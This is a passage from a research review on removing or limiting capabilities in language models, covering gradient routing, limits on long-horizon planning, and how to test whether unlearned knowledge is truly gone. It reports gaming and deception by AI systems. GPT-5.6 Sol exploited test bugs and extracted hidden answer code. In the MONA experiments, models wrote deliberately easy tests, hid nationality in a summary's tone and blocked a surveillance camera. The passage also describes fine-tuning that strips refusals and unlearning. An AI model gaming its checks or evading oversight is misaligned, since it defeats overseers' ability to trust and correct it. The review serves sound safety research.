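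Masking therefore removed more biology knowledge than the weak filter, but also much more knowledge of the adjacent subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that the trade-off is still better, because at any point in training when the weakly filtered model was as poor at the adjacent subjects as the masked model, it was better at biology. This comparison is fair for a developer who needs to remove as much biology as possible. A developer satisfied with a factor of 20 might prefer the weak filter, which is simpler and removes far less medical knowledge. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering could be practical in this case. They share Rathi and Radford's worry about what much larger models could learn from the few documents a filter misses, but their own models are too small to test it.

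Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model. This took about as long after deletion as after filtering the training data.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

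The masked model needed roughly two thirds as many tokens of biology to recover as the original training set contained, which was about 137 million. Part of this resistance could have come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training that were no better at general subjects, it took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's error fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology had been hidden and the rest was missing.

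### Two versions from one training run

A filtered model needs further training to become a full version for vetted users. A model with a removable part should already have the target capability before that part is deleted, so one training run could produce both the full and the restricted version.

With the strictest masking in the Wikipedia experiment, the full model, before deletion, was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Biology text could update too few weights for the model to learn the subject properly. Shilov and colleagues improved the full model by enlarging the reserved part and letting biology text update some shared weights too. On biology, that model matched an ordinary one trained with 70% of the compute before deletion and 12% after it. A full model that vetted users would want seems to require some loss of isolation.

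Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several target capabilities at once. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects, which are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code). In their main test, text about a subject always updated that subject's modules and updated the shared weights half of the time. Switching each subject's modules on or off gives 16 versions of one model.

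In models of 800 million parameters with complete labels, GRAM came close to matching five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their training compute. But a more ordinary method, which trains one model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject, did equally well. A developer with good labels may not need gradient routing to get two versions. GRAM had an advantage when several subjects had to be available together, because combining adapters generally made the model worse.

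GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels in a test with 400-million-parameter models and compared the results with an ordinary training run. On the target subjects, the reduced GRAM model was only as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model and the one meant for adapters were as good as it was at 85%. On general text, GRAM was slightly behind them, at 96% against 99%.

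The advantage is clear, but 60% of the target capability is still a lot to leave in a model. It corresponds to a compute-equivalent loss of only about 1.7. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve at specialist text mostly by learning language in general, which none of these methods tries to remove.

### Do the results carry over to large models?

The best evidence on size comes from the same study, which covered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, target loss increased under filtering, GRAM and adapters, while performance on general text changed little. The reduced models also became harder to retrain. These results are encouraging, but the largest model, though about 20 times the size of the one Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, was less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3.

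Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology, a subject it was supposed to retain, departed from the trend, which they attribute to the method's settings. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

None of these studies tested a finished assistant. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predicted text and did no post-training, which could strengthen or undo the separation. A model that predicts security papers badly may still be able to break into a server. Shilov and colleagues expect a masked model to still be able to use dangerous information in its prompt, as filtered models can.

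Training data that teaches skills can also be hard to label, because a single debugging session may teach both repair and attack. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge. They claim only that routing might make the trade-off more efficient.

Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a learned behaviour, but in a very simple setting. A small network learned to move to one of two squares on a five-by-five grid, and the square it reached was labelled in only some attempts. Routing those attempts to separate modules let the researchers switch off the unwanted destination. With 5% of the squares labelled, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. However, the two destinations had separate modules from the start and were far easier to tell apart than attack and repair.

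## Can long-horizon planning be reduced while short tasks stay intact?

Filtering, unlearning and gradient routing all start from examples of the target capability. A developer can collect these for virology or Spanish, but long-horizon planning, the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps, isn't tied to a subject. An agent (a model that uses tools and keeps acting until it finishes a task) reads and writes much the same kind of text whether it works on a program for ten minutes or ten hours. A developer who wants to reduce performance only on long tasks therefore needs another way to separate them from short ones.

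### Why some researchers want models that plan less

People want to limit long-horizon planning mostly because they fear losing control of AI systems, and less because they fear misuse. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that agents that plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They would therefore ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

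*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an alternative to AI agents called Scientist AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. To keep it from pursuing goals, developers could train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or let it answer only hypothetical questions. One suggested use is researching how to build even smarter AI safely, a task that would be particularly dangerous to give to agents.

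AI systems with reduced long-horizon planning might not be able to compete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) note that employers often pay people for their time, so the economic value of an AI system may depend on how long a task it can complete. If so, a company whose model needs new instructions every ten minutes would be at a serious disadvantage against one whose model works alone all day. The company could still sell a model that is excellent at short tasks, so it matters whether long-horizon planning can be reduced without making the model worse at them.

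### Measuring the time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and tested models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in much less time.

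The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate has an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The estimates became so uncertain because the test had too few hard tasks. METR's January 2026 update expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and only five would take 16 or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours".

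In METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts.

METR revised its measurements again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

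The human times behind these horizons are rough estimates. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions suggests that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a developer who shortens the horizon on coding tasks would have to measure it separately on other kinds of work.

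### What a shorter horizon costs on short tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of METR's results. Suppose a long task is a chain of small subtasks, the agent must succeed at every one, and its chance of failing is the same in each minute of human work. Success then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time:

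success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Suppose a developer takes a model with an eight-hour horizon and makes it less reliable until its horizon is one hour.

| Task length | Success with h = 8 hours | Success with h = 1 hour |
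|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% |

The model now almost never completes long tasks, but it also fails more of the short ones. Failures on ten-minute tasks rise from 1.4% to 10.9%, so a user with fifty such tasks a week would get five or six failures instead of fewer than one. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to the task's length divided by the horizon (t/h), so dividing the horizon by eight multiplies the failures by nearly eight. Only very short tasks are largely unaffected. The model would still succeed 99.3% of the time on a question that takes a person 36 seconds.

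From these numbers, a developer could easily mistake general damage for a directed reduction. The model has lost 99% of its success on eight-hour tasks and about 10% on ten-minute tasks, which is a selectivity of 10. But the damage is general, because an ordinary weaker model with a one-hour horizon would have the same scores.

The commercial cost is also large. Cutting the horizon from eight hours to one halves it three times. Newsroom America reports that horizons double every four months, so the reduction would undo about a year of progress. At the slower pace that Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025, with horizons doubling every 207 days, it would undo about 20 months.

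### Is the failure rate really constant?

Ord's model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth, which suggests that success rates start to fall on shorter tasks than the model predicts, then fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

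Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the failure rate changes during a task:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this finding and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

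The table repeats the cut from eight hours to one with two other curves. The Weibull column uses k = 0.6. The last column uses the type of curve METR fits, with the 80% horizon set to a quarter of the 50% horizon, the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length | Weibull curve | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% → 79% | 98% → 86% |
| 1 hour | 82% → 50% | 89% → 50% |
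| 8 hours | 50% → 9% | 50% → 11% |

Both make the trade-off worse, because more of the long-task ability remains and success on ten-minute tasks falls by 12 to 15 percentage points instead of 10. Hamilton found that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their predictions for very short tasks differ a good deal. According to Ord, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. The loss on easy short tasks, which a developer would particularly want to know, is therefore the least certain part of the estimate.

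Hamilton also found no relation between a model's size and k, and Ord notes that k has changed little as models have improved. Progress has mostly moved the curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to do long tasks but keep its ability to do short ones needs a steeper curve, and making the model generally weaker probably won't steepen it.

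Whether a steeper curve is possible depends on why agents fail long tasks. Hamilton's result suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. If agents mostly fail the hard tasks early, those still working after several hours are mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate drops even if the rate is constant within each task. Ord pointed this out in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that the curves METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

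Zhao analyzed repeated runs. If every task had a constant failure rate, two successes in a row on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. For the median leading model in METR's data, they were as likely as one success on a task of about 1.3 or 1.4 hours, depending on the release. This suggests that the failure rate rises with length, but it could also mean that difficulty for the model grows faster than human time. In the newer release, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The analysis is a single-author preprint, and its assumptions can't be verified with METR's data, so it is better evidence against Hamilton's interpretation than for a rising failure rate.

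### Separating execution from planning

Zhao recommends settling the matter by observing the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did something similar with a very simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, so the model only had to execute it.

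If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 69 at 99%. A drop of 0.9 percentage points in per-step accuracy, which most tests of short tasks would miss, therefore cuts the horizon to a tenth.

The models did worse than this formula predicts. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per step would be enough to cause that drop, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

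Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier turns and found one reason accuracy falls during long tasks. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long records that contained no errors, but were just as susceptible to self-conditioning.

Some models were nearly perfect at one step but poor at fifteen, partly because of a weakness specific to long tasks. This is encouraging for selective reduction, but the weakness was easy to repair. Deleting the earlier turns reduced it, and versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before answering didn't have it at all. Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few steps without it, while the related reasoning model R1 managed over 100. A developer could leave this reasoning out, but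 that would also harm short tasks that need several steps of thought. The experiment also doesn't show how models would perform on real work, where they have to choose their own steps.

### Discounting future reward

A method that cuts more sharply might change a model's ability, its motivation (what training rewarded it for pursuing) or only its opportunity (what the system around it lets it do). The usual way to make reinforcement learning more short-sighted is to discount later rewards, which acts mainly on motivation. The training process maximises

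reward now + γ × reward one step later + γ² × reward two steps later + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect a model's choices if they are large enough. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away is discounted to about 0.5% of its value, so a reward 1,000 times as large as an immediate one still outweighs it about five to one. The same γ can also cover very different lengths of time, because a step may be a single word or a whole session of work.

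Discounting doesn't remove the planning skill a model gained in pretraining. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models learn to write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained only to predict the next token. Discounting could weaken long-horizon ability indirectly by reducing the model's incentive to practise it, but a user could still ask for a long plan.

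### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to prevent reward hacking over several steps. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developer didn't want, such as by tampering with the test. MONA trains each action to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval of that action

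The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later. It may come from a person, a written rule or another model, but it must not depend on the action's actual results. The agent can therefore learn a long strategy if the overseer understands why each step is sensible, but training does not reward it for setting up a trick that succeeds several steps later.

The MONA paper tested the method in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, and its programs scored well on them but badly on a better set of tests. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on the better set.

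In the second, the same model summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, it made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

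The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole under camera surveillance. An agent trained over a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then collected a reward for each box. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of future steps that training took into account in this environment. Longer horizons led to more cheating but also tended to improve performance. When the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

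The approval has to be independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on what a frozen copy of the model later decided, the hidden use of nationality came back.

MONA won't teach an agent a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. The MONA paper gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems. It also doesn't measure how much performance MONA loses on realistic long tasks, since both of its experiments with language models lasted only two steps.

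MONA therefore changes a model's motivation and deliberately leaves much of its ability to do long tasks in place. This addresses the concern of Cohen and colleagues better than it addresses a developer's worry about misuse. It offers no guarantee even against loss of control. Farquhar and colleagues say that a model might still pursue a multi-step trick for reasons unrelated to this training, and they cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model given short-sighted training could learn to plan within its own context.

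### Leaving long tasks out of reinforcement learning

The most direct way to limit an ability is to withhold practice at it. Z.ai's account suggests that practice gave GLM-5.3 much of its hacking skill. If so, a model that never practised day-long tasks would probably be worse at them, though it could still practise short tasks as much as any other model.

Training a model on short problems could also make it better at long tasks. Many of the mathematics and coding problems that suit reinforcement learning take a person little time to solve. If practising them teaches the model to check its work and recover from mistakes, it will probably be able to complete longer tasks too. Removing those problems would prevent this, but it would also weaken the short-task skill the developer wants to keep.

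A developer could test whether long-horizon planning can be reduced selectively by training two copies of a base model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on tasks of all lengths and the other only on tasks under an hour. The reduction would be selective if the second copy matched the first on short tasks but fell behind on long ones by more than an ordinary weaker model would. None of the experiments by Sinha, Farquhar and their colleagues made this comparison or removed long-horizon ability selectively in another way.

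### Limits on steps and memory

A company can also stop an agent after a set number of actions, or erase its memory between sessions. These limits restrict only the agent's opportunity to carry out long plans, leaving its ability to plan unchanged. This is the only approach that can leave short tasks exactly as they were, because the agent can finish them before reaching a limit. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that regulators should base their rules on the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously.

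The effect of a limit depends on what it restricts. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps of their adding task in a single turn, so a limit of ten turns would hardly restrict it. A limit on total computation or text would be harder to get around, but it would also stop some short tasks that need a lot of reasoning. A limit on memory could even help the model with long tasks, because deleting earlier turns made models less likely to repeat their own errors.

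Like filters, these limits are separate from the weights, so they offer no protection once a model is open.

### Chaining short sessions together

A user might get around any of these reductions with software that divides a long task into short sessions and passes notes from one to the next. Dividing the task doesn't help by itself. If a model with a one-hour horizon completes each of eight one-hour sessions half of the time, it completes all eight only 0.4% of the time, the same as if the task were not divided.

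If the software can tell whether each session succeeded and allows up to five attempts at each, the chance of completing a session rises to 97%, and the chance of completing all eight rises to 78%. That is better than the original model's 50% on an eight-hour task, but it takes about twice as much work.

Real chains would do worse than this, because a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when METR ran a model repeatedly on the same task, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Many tasks are also hard to divide or check. A program can often test whether code works, but it can't easily check whether the first hour of a research project went in a promising direction.

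The objection is still serious, because a model that keeps its ability to do short tasks can still do each step in such a chain. The objection also applies to Scientist AI. A system that accurately predicts the results of actions could become part of an agent if other software repeatedly queried it for the next action and carried out the answers.

A useful test would compare the full model, the reduced model and an ordinary weaker model on the same tasks at several lengths. Each model would attempt the tasks once in a single session and once with the best available software for dividing up tasks, checking the work and retrying failures, using the same total amount of computation. If the reduced model came close to the full model when both used the software, the reduction would offer little protection against a determined user. If a large gap remained on long tasks while short-task scores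 stayed equal, the developer would have removed something the software can't easily replace. Repeating the test with a plan written by a person would show whether the missing ability was planning or execution.

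## How can one tell whether a capability is gone or only hidden?

When a model fails a test of weapons biology, the tester learns only that one way of asking for the knowledge didn't work. A developer who says the capability is gone claims that every other way would fail too, at least for anyone with less than a certain amount of money, skill and time. No number of failed attempts can prove that. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour a tester finds is therefore only a lower limit on the worst the model could do.

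*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical requests. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so a tester may ask the model to translate like a professional but may not paste in a French dictionary. One reasonable prompt that works shows that a model possesses a capability, but it is much harder to show that a model doesn't.

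This definition leaves out any capability that fine-tuning could bring back, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, so it is too narrow for a model with open weights. A developer can make a testable claim by naming a method and a budget. For example, it could claim that a team with 1,000 relevant papers and $10,000 of computing can't get the model above 35% on a given test. Testers can then raise the budget until the model scores above 35%.

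### What a failed attempt shows

A tester has to switch off refusals first, because refusal and ignorance can produce the same score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the human experts, who scored about 20%.

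The table lists the main kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the tester adds | What a failure to recover the capability supports |
|---|---|
| Better prompts | A user who can only type is unlikely to get the capability out with a similar number of attempts |
| Worked examples in the prompt | The low score was not due to an unfamiliar format or a misunderstood task |
| Tools and documents | The model lacks more than facts it could look up |
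| Changes to the model's internal activations | The capability is not just below the surface, where a small disturbance would release it |
| Fine-tuning | Little of the capability is left in a form that training can reach with that data and budget |

An automated search for prompts can produce false successes, because a long enough string might make a model output the correct answer to one particular question even if the model lacks the knowledge. Che and colleagues guarded against this by searching for additions to the prompt that worked on any question.

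Changing activations can mislead in a similar way. O'Brien and colleagues looked for changes that would make their filtered models answer 32 biology questions correctly, and found that the same changes also raised scores on other questions. But scores rose only when the models could see the four answer options, not in the cloze format, which hides them. They suspect that the changes improved the models' guessing rather than uncovering hidden biology knowledge.

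A model that passes a stronger test can still fail a weaker one. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long fine-tuning but answered well when the prompt contained the right summary. Circuit breaking prevented models from using such summaries, but fine-tuning undid it. A developer therefore can't rely on the last test in the table alone.

### Checking a test on a model with a known secret

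A test that fails to recover an ability may be too weak. To check the test, testers need a model that they know has a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller open model. They also locked models on mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

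On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on the others, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the training examples mattered a good deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models overtook Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude model. The same problem would affect any test for an ability beyond that of the available experts.

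A tester who lacks good examples can use reinforcement learning instead, provided a program can mark the answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so closely that it almost never reached a right answer for the training to reward. It recovered nothing from a locked model that produced random text. So if a model hardly ever succeeded at a difficult skill such as building attacks before the training, a failure to restore that skill with reinforcement learning is weak evidence that it is gone.

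These locks were also fairly easy to open, perhaps because Greenblatt and colleagues added them by fine-tuning finished models, which may change a model only superficially. In a toy task with models of 18 million parameters, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to open, though all of them did open. Other researchers still use password-locked models to compare elicitation methods, and Che and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, as an example. A test should at least be able to open a password lock, but a real capability may be hidden in a more complicated way.

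### Eleven attacks on unlearned models

Che and colleagues studied models in which nobody knew how much of the capability was left. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and saved the model at eight stages of each method. One model published by other researchers brought the total to 65. They tried 11 attacks on these models, five that worked through the prompt and six that tampered with the activations or weights.

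The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions for the best version of some of the methods. Random guessing would score 25%. ELM stands for "erasure of language memory", and TAR is a method that trains a model to withstand simulated tampering.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
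| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% |

The best prompt attack on the circuit-breaking model raised its score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40, restoring about nine tenths of the original model's margin above chance. Testing with prompts alone would therefore have made circuit breaking look highly successful. TAR resisted attack best, but the model could barely write fluently and scored 1.2 out of 10 on conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original.

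Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples brought back over 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step brought back more than 25 points. The training text came from biology papers and Wikipedia articles. That little text could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This agrees with what Deeb and Roger found by retraining on separate facts.

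Fine-tuning also gave some indication of how much capability untried attacks could recover. The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much capability as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the research team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A company with a closed model could therefore fine-tune it privately to get a cautious estimate of what future users might extract by prompting.

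That estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, as the five exceptions show. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because all of them come from one base model and many are successive stages of the same training run.

Later studies mostly show how much the result depends on the tester's effort. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained unlearned models on 1,020 biology questions and tested them on 255 others. When the search over learning rates was wide enough, none of the well-known unlearning methods it tested prevented recovery. A developer who had tried only one rate might have reported that the removal was lasting.

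Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched over settings in the same way for 21 open models and found at least one attack that worked on each, though they tested refusals rather than missing abilities. They also cite a review that found developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. It seems sensible to give a developer's own failed attacks less weight than those of someone who wants the attack to succeed.

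### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before the company released its weights in August 2025. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The researchers imagined an attacker with a skilled team, good data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking.

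In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four in-house tests and lower on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach the "High" level in either field, even after this training. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

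Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most of the tests at least one of the other models already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. They did not retrain the other three, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. These results support the claim that releasing gpt-oss made little difference at the time. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open model releases that each add a little could eventually reach a dangerous level.

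Halving the biology text in gpt-oss's training data apparently did very little to reduce its ability in biology. After Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well in biology. o4-mini had about the same general ability but was trained without the cut in biology text. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a filter worked just because the developer used one.

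Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much from extra biology text, but they list as a limitation that they didn't test this by giving gpt-oss the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The study therefore measured how dangerous the model could become with more practice, but not how quickly someone could supply the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

The model results are now old, but the approach has gained support. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning necessary before any release of weights. It also recommends that developers test other changes users make to open models, such as merging or compressing them.

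### Relearning curves

Fine-tuning can uncover an ability or teach a new one, and the final score doesn't show which happened. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters that were trained on protein sequences, excluding viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The models had never trained on those proteins before fine-tuning, so even near-full recovery doesn't by itself show that a capability was hidden.

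The amount of training needed for recovery does differ. A tester should therefore plot the score after several amounts of retraining, alongside the same curve for a control model that never learned the capability but has the same size, design and general training. This table uses invented scores for a four-option test on which the original model scored 70%.

| Training examples | Capability hidden | Capability removed | Never-trained control |
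|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 62% | 31% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 46% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 69% | 69% |

The three models look alike before and after retraining. But 100 examples into retraining, the first model has recovered 80% of what it lost, while the control has learned almost nothing. The difference must come from what was already in the first model's weights.

If retraining restores the capability in the reduced model no faster than it teaches it to the control, then that retraining had nothing to build on that the control lacks. This is the strongest practical evidence that the capability has been removed, because the tester doesn't have to guess where or how it might be hidden. However, it covers only the kinds of retraining that the tester tried.

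Dividing the two amounts of training gives a simple summary:

relearning ratio = training the reduced model needs / training the control needs

A ratio near 1 suggests that the capability was removed, and a ratio near 0 suggests that it was hidden. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the ratio is 0.15 for RMU and 1.08 for selective gradient masking, with the weakly filtered model as the control.

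The choice of control can affect these figures. A weak filter lets some of the target text through, so the control may learn faster than a model without the knowledge would, which makes a hidden capability harder to detect. A strict filter avoids this but also removes related knowledge, which may slow the control down. Shilov and colleagues used both filters, and the two controls relearned at nearly the same speed.

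A tester should report the amount of training in examples, computing and money, because an attacker may be short of only one of them. Wallace and colleagues note, for example, that a novice probably couldn't have put together some of the data they used on gpt-oss.

Reporting only the accuracy at the end of retraining could hide a successful attack, because too much retraining can make the score fall again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) follows Deeb and Roger in retraining on 80% of the target material and testing on the rest. It averages the accuracy over several passes through the data and reports the highest average. The averaging reduces the effect of a single lucky result.

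For a leading model, the biggest obstacle is the cost of the control, which requires a second full training run. A developer could compare smaller versions of the two models instead, but the results might not hold for the full-size models. In the protein models, the computing needed to restore the missing ability grew with model size.

### When slow relearning misleads

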